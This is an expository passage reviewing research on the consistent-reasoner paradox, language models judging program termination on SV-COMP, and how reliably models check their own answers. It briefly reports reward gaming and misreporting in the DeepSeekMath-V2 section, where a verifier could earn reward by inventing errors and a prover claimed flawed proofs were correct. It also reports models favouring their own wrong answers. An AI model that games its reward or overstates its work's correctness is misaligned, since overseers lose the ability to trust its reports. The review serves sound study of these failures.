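They call a system a *consistent reasoner* if it answers a problem correctly however the problem is worded. For example, it should give the same answer whether it is asked if John is taller than Lisa or if Lisa is shorter than John. In one of their main examples, a patient named Jen has two chemotherapy treatments, with dosage rates $a_1$ and $a_2$ per second, and needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest total time. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the best plan is two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. In general, Jen should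 use only the faster treatment, and if the rates are equal, any split is equally good.

The wording matters because a sentence can describe a rate by giving a program that prints it to any requested accuracy. For example, a program that prints 0.5, 0.50, 0.500 and so on describes the same number as "1/2". We can see how the five parts of the paradox work by fixing the second rate at 1/2 and varying only the first.

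**I. A system that is always right exists if each problem has only one wording.** The only tie among these problems is the one where $a_1$ is exactly 1/2. The system can store the one sentence that describes this tie, along with an acceptable answer. For any other sentence, it computes $a_1$ more and more accurately until it can tell which rate is larger, which it always eventually can. Bastounis and colleagues call such a system SpecialBot.

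**II. A system that accepts every wording and always answers is wrong infinitely often.** The proof idea is familiar from `contrary`. Describe $a_1$ by a program that runs the system on this very question and prints 1/2 while it waits. Suppose the system answers after s steps. If its answer uses the first treatment at all, the program changes $a_1$ to $1/2 - 2^{-s}$, which makes the second treatment strictly better. If its answer uses only the second treatment, the program changes $a_1$ to $1/2 + 2^{-s}$. Either way the answer is wrong. (The change is small enough to be compatible with every approximation the program has already printed.)

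**III. Detecting the errors is harder than solving the problems.** Suppose we are given a correct answer, "use only the first treatment", and the system answered "use only the second". The system's answer is also correct only if the two treatments' rates are exactly equal. So the correct answer doesn't help us check the system's unless we can tell whether two numbers are equal, and no finite number of matching digits shows that. Randomised checkers don't solve this, because none is right with probability above one half on every input.

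**IV. Some correct answers have no proof.** Here the program for $a_1$ prints 1/2 while it searches through all proofs in some fixed formal system. If it finds a proof that a particular plan is best for this question, it changes $a_1$ slightly so that the plan isn't best. If the formal system proves nothing false, the search never succeeds. Then $a_1$ is exactly 1/2, so every split is correct, but the formal system can't prove that any of them is. Bastounis and colleagues write that no AI can explain such an answer. That holds for a fixed set of axioms, but the argument above explains the answer to anyone who trusts those axioms.

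**V. A trustworthy system exists if it may answer "I don't know".** Given a question and a time limit of M minutes, it returns either "I know", with a correct answer and a proof, or "I don't know". In the simplified version, it computes the two rates with increasing accuracy until they differ or time runs out. It therefore returns "I know" whenever the rates differ and M is large enough, and always returns "I don't know" on a tie.

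The difficulty comes from having to handle all the wordings at once. Bastounis and colleagues stress that this differs from the familiar point that some problems have no algorithm, because part I shows that some program solves every problem in the collection.

### The "I don't know" function

For a system that never answers wrongly, Bastounis and colleagues define an *"I don't know" function* Ξ over the possible questions. It is 1 for a question q that the system will answer and 0 for one on which the system always returns "I don't know".

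In part V the system eventually answers every question except the ties. Its function is semi-decidable. Let A(q, n) be 1 if the two rates in question q have turned out to differ after n steps of computation, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\Xi(q) = \lim_{n\to\infty} A(q,n),$$

and once A(q, n) becomes 1, it stays 1. So a 1 is final, but a 0 may mean only that n is still too small.

A reduction from halting shows that the function isn't decidable. Take any program p, and describe $a_1$ by a program that prints 1/2 while p is running and switches to printing $1/2 + 2^{-s}$ if p halts after s steps. The rates differ if and only if p halts, so a method that always recognised ties would decide halting.

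This is why the system needs the limit M. Without a limit, a system that answered every question except the ties, and always stopped to return "I don't know" on a tie, would compute Ξ. With a limit, the system always stops, but it returns some of its "I don't know" answers only because it ran out of time.

A designer can also fix M permanently, say at ten minutes on a particular computer. The resulting system's "I don't know" function *is* decidable, since we can find its value by running the system for ten minutes. The system is just as trustworthy as before, but it never answers some questions it could have answered with more time, such as those where the rates differ only in the trillionth digit. This makes it another example of the checker C. The "I don't know" function has to be undecidable only if the system must eventually answer everything except the ties.

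### Does the paradox apply to real systems?

Bastounis and colleagues claim that the paradox applies to any artificial general intelligence. Their claim requires such a system to accept questions of any length, and they defend this requirement with a thought experiment. A person sees a long string of zeros ending in a 1, in a window with a scrollbar, and is asked for the last digit. The person can scroll to the end and answer, however long the string is. A system that passes every version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a human, must be able to do this too, so it can't have a maximum input length.

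The argument doesn't establish what the paradox needs. The person reads only the end of the string, and a language model with a limited context window could do the same by using a tool that opens the end of a file. Part II needs a system that correctly handles *every* description of a number, including programs that take centuries to print a useful digit. No human can do that, so a judge couldn't use that task to tell a machine from a person.

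They also give a version for finite storage. Any system that always answers fails on some question that is at most 3,300 characters longer than the system's own code, when written in the programming language MATLAB. Allowing about a dozen more characters gives a trillion such questions. Anyone with enough storage for the system therefore has enough for the questions. But as with `contrary`, a question that contains a large model's weights doesn't fit into that model's context window, although one that calls the model over the internet would.

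Even then, the result is a worst-case guarantee. We can't infer from it how often a system errs on rates that a hospital would write down, such as 1/10 and 1/2. The conclusion that a general system can't be "almost sure" also goes too far. Part III shows that every randomised checker has some input on which it is right at most half the time, but it may be right 99% of the time on other inputs. These figures are probabilities of a correct verdict over repeated coin tosses on one fixed question. Someone who answers 95% of a thousand different questions correctly has a different kind of confidence, which the theorem doesn't limit.

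In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) uses the paradox to argue that benchmarks should give credit for abstaining, but accepts that current language models don't strictly belong to the class of systems the theorem covers. Ravikumar also distinguishes the "I don't know" function from abstention in practice, where a model declines to answer because its estimated confidence is below some threshold. Such a threshold can be useful, and its usefulness can be measured, but it doesn't make the answers the model does give certain.

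The paper by Bastounis and colleagues also includes demonstrations with two chatbots, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, which newer models have long since replaced. Both got one dosage question right and another wrong. Both also failed to check a different proposed answer, even when they had solved the problem and the prompt included a correct solution. These results are weak evidence for the theorem, because for any fixed question there is some program that answers it correctly, and the theorem doesn't predict which everyday questions a given chatbot will get wrong.

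## How well do language models judge whether a program halts?

On a standard collection of C programs, the best language models of 2025 judged termination about as well as the best specialised tools, but they often couldn't give valid evidence for a correct verdict. These results come from a study, first released in January 2026 and later revised, that tested five models on 2,328 programs from the 2025 Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). Research teams enter this annual contest with tools that try to prove facts about other programs.

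### The test

Each program can receive arbitrary inputs, and the question is whether it stops on all of them. A single input that makes it run forever is enough for the answer to be no. For example, this program runs forever if x starts as an even number:

```
x = any whole number
while x is even:
    x = x + 2
stop
```

The researchers let models answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to supply a *witness*, the competition's name for a certificate. Here the witness is a graph of the program's path into the loop and back to its start, with the conditions that hold along the way (in the example, that x is even). The researchers passed each graph to UAutomizer, a competing tool that also checks witnesses.

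In the 2025 software verification contest, SV-COMP, tools could answer that a program terminates without giving evidence. The official report, *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025), lists termination among the properties for which the contest had no supported format for a proof of correctness. The organisers checked such proofs in 2026, but only as a trial that didn't affect the score, according to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026).

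The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), whose training included records of programs running. The researchers collected 20 answers per program from each. When they combined ten answers into one, GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, out of a possible 4,079. Of the competition's tools, only PROTON did better, with 3,685. UAutomizer scored 3,334 and the third-placed tool, AProVE, 2,219. (The models weren't official entrants, and they ran on different hardware from the tools, so the comparison is approximate.)

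These programs are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The researchers argue against memorisation on several grounds, including that renaming variables and functions made no difference and that scores fell on longer programs. The fall in scores is weak evidence, because longer programs are also harder to memorise.

### When an answer is worth giving

A correct "terminates" earns 2 points. A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point if a checker confirms the witness and nothing otherwise. "Unknown" earns 0. Wrongly answering "terminates" loses 32 points, and wrongly answering "does not terminate" loses 16.

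Suppose a model believes with probability p that a program terminates. The expected score for answering "terminates" is

$$2p - 32(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if p > 32/34 = 16/17, or about 94%. A model that is right 90% of the time would lose 1.4 points per answer on average, and would do better to answer "unknown" every time.

For "does not terminate", let q be the probability that this verdict is right, and w the chance that a correct verdict comes with a valid witness. The expected score is

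$$qw - 16(1-q),$$

which is above zero only if q > 16/(16 + w). With a guaranteed witness, w = 1 and the threshold is again 16/17. But only about 41% of GPT-5's correct non-termination verdicts came with a valid witness, and with w = 0.41 the threshold rises to about 97.5%.

That calculation assumes the model can't test its witness before answering. If it can, and the witness fails, the model should switch to "unknown", because a failed witness can't earn any points and the model could still lose 16 points for its verdict.

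In the prompt, the researchers told the models that errors lose points, that a wrong "terminates" is the worst error, and that answering "unknown" loses no points. They didn't say how many points each error loses, so the models couldn't have worked out the 94% threshold. To use that threshold, a model would also need calibrated confidence. If it is right only 85% of the time when it is "95% sure", it will lose points by applying the threshold.

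The total score is a poor guide to the number of errors. Beyer and Strejček explain that the competition gives each category of programs equal weight, however many it contains. The termination programs include 34 that test bit-level arithmetic and 1,820 in a category called "Other". One wrong "terminates" therefore lowers the score by about 548 points in the small category and about 10 in the large one. One such mistake on a bit-level program could outweigh the 165-point gap between GPT-5 and PROTON.

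### Ten answers instead of one

The researchers tried a simple rule for when a model should abstain. They took ten answers to the same question, kept the verdict if all ten agreed, and otherwise recorded "unknown".

| Model | Score with one answer | Share "unknown" | Score with ten answers | Share "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 0.5% | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 0.3% | 3,448 | 8% |
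| CWM | 1,491 | 6% | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2% | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 26% | 546 | 30% |

On single answers, Qwen3-32B scored barely above 0, which is what a program that always prints "unknown" would get. The unanimity rule raised its score by 2,670 points without any new training, and with it the model beat the termination prover AProVE.

A model can abstain often and still score badly. GPT-4o answered "unknown" far more often than any other model on single answers, yet it got the only negative score because it was wrong so often on the programs where it did give a verdict.

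Unanimity removes errors that vary from one sample to the next, but not errors the model makes every time. If the model's answers are independent draws and it is wrong on a particular program half of the time, the chance that all ten answers are wrong is $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand. If it is wrong 95% of the time, that chance is $0.95^{10}$, about 60%. So a unanimous verdict is not sound, and whether it is worth giving depends on how often unanimous verdicts are wrong. A unanimous "terminates" is worth giving only if fewer than one in 17 are wrong.

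The rule also discards correct answers. A model that is right on a program 90% of the time gives ten correct answers in a row only about 35% of the time. This lowers F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's non-termination verdicts that are right with the share of non-terminating programs it finds. With "unknown" counted as an error, Qwen3-32B's F1 for non-termination fell from 0.78 to 0.59 under the unanimity rule. The rule is therefore harmful to someone who needs an answer for every program, but very useful when mistakes are very harmful.

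### Right verdicts without valid evidence

GPT-5 nearly always recognised programs that can run forever, with an F1 for non-termination of 0.97 on single answers. Yet the checker rejected most of the witnesses GPT-5 wrote for them. A model could fail this way by guessing the verdict from the look of the code, or by understanding the loop and then making a mistake in the graph. The 41% figure is somewhat pessimistic, since the researchers used one checker and the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it.

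To see how much of the difficulty came from the graph format, the researchers designed a simpler witness, a logical condition describing exactly which inputs make the program run forever. For the program above, the condition is "x is even". They wrote the correct conditions by hand for 40 short non-terminating programs and used Z3, an automatic logic solver, to check whether each model's condition was equivalent to theirs.

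Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the condition right on the first attempt 87% of the time, compared with 80% for the graph. With three attempts, the figures were 96% and 83%. CWM and Qwen3-32B also did better with conditions than with graphs. On another 40 programs with products and squares of variables, Claude's first-attempt rate for conditions was about 77%.

The format therefore explains part of the gap, but program length probably matters more. Models usually wrote valid graphs for these short programs. In the full test, programs averaged 10,356 tokens when GPT-5 gave a correct verdict but an invalid witness, compared with 4,874 when the witness was valid.

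Scoring these conditions by exact match is stricter than proving non-termination requires. Take this program from the test:

```
i = any whole number
while i is between -5 and 5:
    if i > 0: i = i - 1
    if i < 0: i = i + 1
stop
```

Any starting value from −5 to 5 moves to 0 and stays there forever. CWM gave the condition "i = 0", which the researchers marked wrong because it leaves out the other ten values. However, one input that runs forever is enough to show that the program doesn't always terminate.

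The simpler format is less demanding than a certificate in another way, because Z3 only compared the model's condition with a human's and did not analyze the program. A new program has no human-written condition to compare against, and someone would still have to prove that the inputs described by the model's condition make the program run forever.

### Long programs and several threads

The programs ranged from 45 tokens to almost 97,000. When the researchers split them by length into three equal groups, scores fell as the programs got longer. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly judged to terminate averaged 13,492 tokens, compared with 4,422 for those it correctly judged to terminate. The researchers don't call length the cause, because longer programs also tend to have more variables and more complicated control flow.

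GPT-5 made almost no errors on simple loops, arrays and recursion. Its main weakness was multi-threaded code, in which several sequences of instructions run at once and can interleave in many ways. These programs made up about 6% of the test, and GPT-5 failed on 15% of them, mostly by claiming that a terminating program could run forever. In the largest group, with about 26% of the programs, it failed on 1.3%. (Two other groups had even higher failure rates, but contained very few programs.)

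*Assessing Large Language Models in Verifying Concurrent Programs* (2026) tested models on other kinds of bug in multi-threaded code. GPT-5 did best when each thread's memory operations took effect in the order written. No model was reliable under the looser rules of real processors, which can reorder those operations.

### Later models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models in the termination study. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including the newer Claude Opus 4.7, on 500 SV-COMP tasks. Only 100 of the tasks were about termination, and the rest covered properties such as memory safety. The models had to judge whether a property holds without a witness or chain of thought, so the test may understate what they can do.

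Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.3% of the tasks where the property holds and 92.0% of those where it doesn't. That looks good enough to pass the 94% threshold, but it depends on the mix of tasks. Half of these tasks were violations. If every missed violation was a wrong "holds", the share of its "holds" verdicts that were right is

$$\frac{0.983}{0.983 + 0.080} \approx 92.5\%,$$

which would lose points under the competition's scoring. In SV-COMP's original collection, the property holds in about 80% of tasks. With the same two accuracies, about 98% of "holds" verdicts would be right and answering would pay. A model therefore can't decide whether to answer from its accuracy alone. It also needs to know how common violations are among the questions it gets.

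Length was still a problem, mainly for finding violations. Claude Opus 4.7 found 77.7% of the violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Bayer and colleagues had a language model classify the 1,069 missed violations across all the models. In 44% of cases the model overlooked the input that triggers the problem, and in 27% it found the problem but then dismissed it. One of their examples subtracts 2 from a positive number x until x is exactly 0. If x is odd, the loop never ends, because this type of C variable wraps round from 1 to a huge odd number instead of becoming negative. Mistral Large 3 noticed the wrapping but still concluded that x must reach 0.

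Other researchers have language models supply the missing evidence for "terminates". In Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, a model proposes a *ranking function*, a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and can't fall forever. Consider

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If y starts out negative, x grows at first, so x alone can't prove termination. But −y falls on every pass, and once y is positive, x also falls on every pass until the loop ends. The pair (−y, x) therefore proves termination, if we ignore the size limits on C's integers, as Li and colleagues do. A separate program checks that the model hasn't altered the original code and that the proposed quantities behave this way. If the check fails, the model gets an explanation and can try again, up to five times. The system returns either "terminates",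 with a certificate that serves the same purpose as a formal proof, or "unknown".

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, this system proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, 22 more than the latest version of PROTON, which SV-COMP (2026) lists as the winner of that year's termination category. On a subset of 170 programs, it proved 163 with GPT-5.5 and 160 with Claude Opus 4.7. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* (2026) describes a related system that has the model guess an upper limit on the number of passes through a loop instead. With DeepSeek's model, that system proved 140 of the same 170. Most of the 358 programs are small, and all of them terminate, so these results don't show how well models find loops that run forever.

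### Why high scores don't contradict the theorem

These tests cover finite collections of programs, so even a perfect score wouldn't conflict with the halting theorem. The models could answer "unknown" but still made mistakes.

The SV-COMP collection leaves out the hardest cases by design. Every task comes with an expected result, so somebody must already have worked out whether the program terminates. This excludes programs whose halting is an open problem, such as the Goldbach program. Many of the included programs also have a finite number of possible states. The loop that subtracts 2, for example, has one 32-bit variable, so a checker could in principle follow each of its roughly four billion starting values until the variable reached 0 or repeated a value.

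The termination study calls it striking that language models rival specialised tools on an undecidable problem but lag behind them on decidable ones such as logic puzzles. It suggests that this is because the puzzles are mostly artificial, while SV-COMP's programs are closer to what people write. That explanation seems right, and it also shows that decidability predicts little about how hard a benchmark is.

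The unsettled cases can be much shorter than anything in the competition. In August 2026, 1,094 six-state Turing machines were still undecided, each short enough to fit on one line of text. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, applied a system built on Google's Gemini models to these machines. The system runs a machine, looks for patterns on its tape, guesses arithmetic rules that summarise many steps, and then tries to prove the rules in Lean.

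For eleven machines with no documented analysis, it found and proved exact rules. Each machine halts if and only if a short arithmetic process, similar to Antihydra's, ever reaches a certain kind of value. Dos Santos and colleagues could then simulate the machines much faster and state precisely what remained to be proved, but nobody yet knows whether any of the eleven halts.

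## How reliably do language models check their own answers?

Most language models check their own answers poorly. They often judge their own wrong answers to be correct, and some reject correct answers that a few lines of code could confirm. Developers can train a model to do much better, at least in mathematics, and a stronger model often catches errors that the original one misses. The halting problem explains few of these failures, because nearly all the questions used to test the models are decidable.

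### Puzzles with an easy check

Early hopes for self-verification came from the idea that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this idea on OpenAI's GPT-4 with puzzles whose solutions a short program can check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to restack some blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with names that hide what the actions do.

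GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate prompt asked GPT-4 whether the solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. The software added this critique to the next prompt and repeated the cycle until GPT-4 accepted a solution or 15 rounds had passed. Stechly and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a program that is always right. In the simplest version, the only feedback GPT-4 received was that its last answer was wrong. They also tried giving no feedback and repeating the original question up to 15 times until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the share of puzzles solved.

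| Puzzle | One answer | Self-critique | Program replies "wrong" | Up to 15 tries, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-critique lowered the score on three of the four puzzles, though on the Game of 24 the difference was only two puzzles out of a hundred. The score in graph colouring dropped because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It judged 72.4% of the 500 colourings in that test correctly, whereas rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%.

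Checking a colouring means comparing the colours at the two ends of each link, but GPT-4's critiques often mentioned links that didn't exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong. These failures have nothing to do with undecidability, or even with hard computation.

Much of the gain from the outside program came from having more tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, and the checker is always right, then k tries succeed with probability

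$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If every try at a Game of 24 puzzle had an independent 5% chance of success (p = 0.05), 15 tries (k = 15) would solve about 54% of the puzzles. GPT-4 solved only 28%, presumably because some puzzles are so much harder for it than others that even 15 tries rarely solve them.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, which fits three of the puzzles but not Blocksworld. There, GPT-4's success rate rose from 60% to 87% when it was told the first mistake in its plan rather than only that the plan was wrong.

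### Accepting one's own mistakes

Several later experiments found the opposite fault, with models accepting too many wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. When the models could check and revise their answers over five rounds, average accuracy fell slightly, from 41.2% to 38.6%.

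A model that accepts most of its own wrong answers may accept other models' wrong answers just as often. To test this, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. Their analysis of the 122,364 judgments adjusted for how readily each model accepts wrong answers in general and how plausible each model's mistakes are. All six still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

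The *odds* of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and an *odds ratio* is one set of odds divided by another. Suppose a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With an odds ratio of 2.32, the odds for its own wrong answers are 1.5 × 2.32 = 3.48, so it accepts about 78% of them. With an odds ratio of 8.53, it accepts about 93%. An odds ratio of 8.53 therefore doesn't mean that the model accepts its own wrong answers 8.53 times as often as other models'.

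The models might prefer their own answers, right or wrong. Jin and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and found that models do favour their own correct answers too. The preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but models varied widely. It was about 26 points stronger for wrong answers in Google's Gemma-4, and about 7 points stronger for correct answers in Microsoft's Phi-4. So general self-preference explains part of the effect, and perhaps all of it for some models.

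Self-preference also depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or none in four models that revised texts to meet checkable instructions. It reports that the bias is clearest when a model scores or compares the quality of free-form text.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared self-verification with checks by models from the same family and from other families, and found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models became stronger, they became less useful for checking their own work but more useful for checking the work of models from other families.

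### Bringing in another model

In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) changed only the checker. Small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each mathematics problem four times. If the answers disagreed, a checker examined one solution for each distinct answer. For each solution, the checker had to quote the facts used, list the conditions the solution relied on, and mark any conditions that didn't hold. The software chose an answer that passed, or kept the most common answer if none did.

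The checker was either the small model itself or gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with 117 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows how often at least one of the four answers was right, which is the best any checker could achieve.

| Benchmark | Most common answer | Small model checks itself | Larger model checks | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 88.5% | 85.1% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
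| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 56.4% | 54.1% | 62.3% | 68.8% |
| JEEBench (engineering entrance exam) | 24.0% | 21.8% | 27.5% | 41.8% |

Self-checking lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, although the loss on JEEBench could be due to chance. In one problem, the pay was $4 for each lawn mowing after the first four. The small model copied this condition word for word, then approved a solution that counted $4 for every mowing.

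Agrawal and colleagues explain the numbers with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the checker passes a correct answer than a wrong one. On part of GSM8K, an answer that appeared only once in four tries was correct 9.7% of the time, and one that appeared three times was correct 77.8% of the time. A pass from the checker multiplies the rare answer's odds of being correct by the likelihood ratio. For self-checks the ratio was 1.6, which raises 9.7% only to about 15%. The rare answer is still much less likely to be correct than the common one, so a system that switches to it usually makes its answer worse. For the larger model the ratio was 47.5, which raises 9.7% to about 84%.

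Accuracy rose further, to 94.1%, 66.0% and 36.7%, when Agrawal and colleagues let the larger model reason freely and then name the best answer, instead of following the elaborate checking procedure. With that stricter procedure, the model more often rejected all four answers as the problems got harder, even when one of them was right.

This experiment doesn't separate the effect of the checker's independence from the effect of its strength. The larger model comes from another developer, has at least nine times as many parameters, and was trained in step-by-step reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues also didn't measure how often it could solve the original problems by itself. If it nearly always could, there would be little reason to use it only as a checker.

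In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) ran into the same difficulty with stronger models. The test used 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with five errors planted in each. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

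Song also found that a cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. Starting a fresh session, so that Claude no longer saw the conversation in which it wrote the text, made no significant difference. The evidence is not very strong, because Song had no raw output for Claude's reviews and had to exclude one run of doubtful origin. The errors were also planted, so the test can't show whether Claude overlooks mistakes it makes itself.

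### Self-checks as a confidence score

A self-check can be useful even if its verdicts are often wrong, as long as it gives correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones. A system could then answer when the score is high and abstain when it is low. Phalod (2026) tested this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, using five small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. After each model chose an answer, Phalod used a second prompt to ask it whether that answer was correct. The confidence score was the probability the model assigned to "True" versus "False".

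Phalod compared this with two scores that need no second prompt, because they come from the probabilities used to choose the answer. One uses the average log-probability per token of each option, and the other uses the total. The measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, self-verification worked well for Alibaba's Qwen-7B, with an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.753 for the total score and 0.555 for the average score. A user who accepts a 10% error rate could let the model answer 46% of the questions with self-verification, 33% with the total score, and 1% with the average score.

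TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. On these questions, self-verification scored only 0.667 for Qwen-7B, compared with 0.742 for the total score. For the tiny TinyLlama, self-verification scored 0.363, so wrong answers usually got more confidence than correct ones. Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning in its own answer but miss a fluent falsehood. That is plausible, but the two sets of questions differ in many other ways.

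Self-verification was useless on both sets for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which is about the same size as Qwen-7B. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepSeek trained the model to reason at length before answering, but the test scored the options directly, without letting it reason. The model got just 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, hardly better than guessing among four options.

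A score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Phalod found cases where self-verification ranked answers better than the average score did, but the probabilities it gave were further from the true success rates. A system that abstains below a certain score can still work well in such cases.

### Grading informal proofs

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language are harder to check than answers to school problems, because each step may rely on unstated assumptions and a grader has to decide whether a gap is harmless. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six language models grade proofs of Olympiad-level problems. Other language models had written the proofs, and human experts had already graded them.

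They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates: the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. A grader that accepts everything scores 50%. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. (For most of the proofs, anything less than full marks counted as flawed, so some of the "flawed" proofs had only small gaps.)

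As with the verdicts on programs, how far one can trust an accepted proof depends on the share of correct proofs among those the model checks. If a model accepts 87.7% of correct proofs and rejects 87.7% of flawed ones, and 30% of the proofs it checks are correct, about one accepted proof in four is flawed.

The prompt's wording mattered as much as the choice of model. One prompt that required strict step-by-step grading cut the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 27.3%, because it made the model reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a model grading line by line can miss how a later part of the proof justifies an earlier one.

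Smaller models accepted more flawed proofs than the frontier models did. Sometimes they repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times, they filled a gap with their own argument and accepted the proof as if the argument had been there. One of the more successful prompts uses this tendency by having the model repair the proof, then reject it if the repair took more than a trivial fix.

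No single prompt led gpt-oss-120b to find all 140 known errors, but 12 different prompts together led it to find 137. A model that looks for errors in 12 ways will also report some that aren't there, so to grade proofs, Naik and colleagues built a second set of 12 calls and accepted a proof if the model accepted it in at least eight. On one of the three collections of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% with no further training. Judging a proof from several angles evidently removes grading errors that remain with a single prompt.

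### Training a model to check itself

Developers usually train models to produce correct answers and hope that the ability to recognise them will follow. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the two abilities separately. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, on two versions of each of three small Qwen models. One version earned rewards for solving mathematics problems, and the other only for correctly judging its own solutions, half of which were right and half wrong.

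They then had the models judge solutions by another model. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 45.6% of the time before training. Training it to solve problems barely changed its accuracy, to 45.9%, but training it to judge solutions raised its accuracy to 62.3%. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, improved by similar amounts with both kinds of training, from 64.5% to 68.8% with one and 69.5% with the other. So the claim that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check solutions may hold only for very small models.

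Models trained only to judge also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens. The method needs reference answers to label the solutions as right or wrong. It also discards every problem on which all the model's attempts failed, so the model gets no practice judging its work on problems it can't solve.

Proofs have no single final answer to compare with a reference. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe this as the main obstacle in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They first trained a verifier on proofs that human experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the errors it reported. So they trained another model to check whether those errors were real, and made the verifier's reward depend on that too.

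They then turned to the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new training rewarded honest assessments. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score the model gives itself, and m the quality of its written self-assessment, all between 0 and 1. For properly formatted output, the reward is

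$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

When m = 1, a model that writes a worthless proof and rates it as worthless gets 0.24, while one that rates the same proof as perfect gets 0. A correct proof with a correct self-assessment gets 1. The model therefore does best if it finds and fixes its errors before finishing and reports any that remain.

This reward teaches the model to give the most likely verdict, but not to be calibrated. Suppose a proof's correct score is either 1 or 0, and the model thinks it is 1 with probability p. Then claiming 1 earns an expected 0.24p from the second term, and claiming 0 earns 0.24(1 − p). Claiming 0.5 always earns 0.12, which is never more than the better of the other two. So the model has no incentive to report doubt, even when it is only 60% sure.

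For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

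This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to check its own work, but it comes from competition problems, which have short solutions that experts can grade. Errors still get through in research-level work. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on unsolved mathematics problems and withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The true number with errors may be higher, since other mathematicians had had only a day to check them.

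### What training and a second checker can fix

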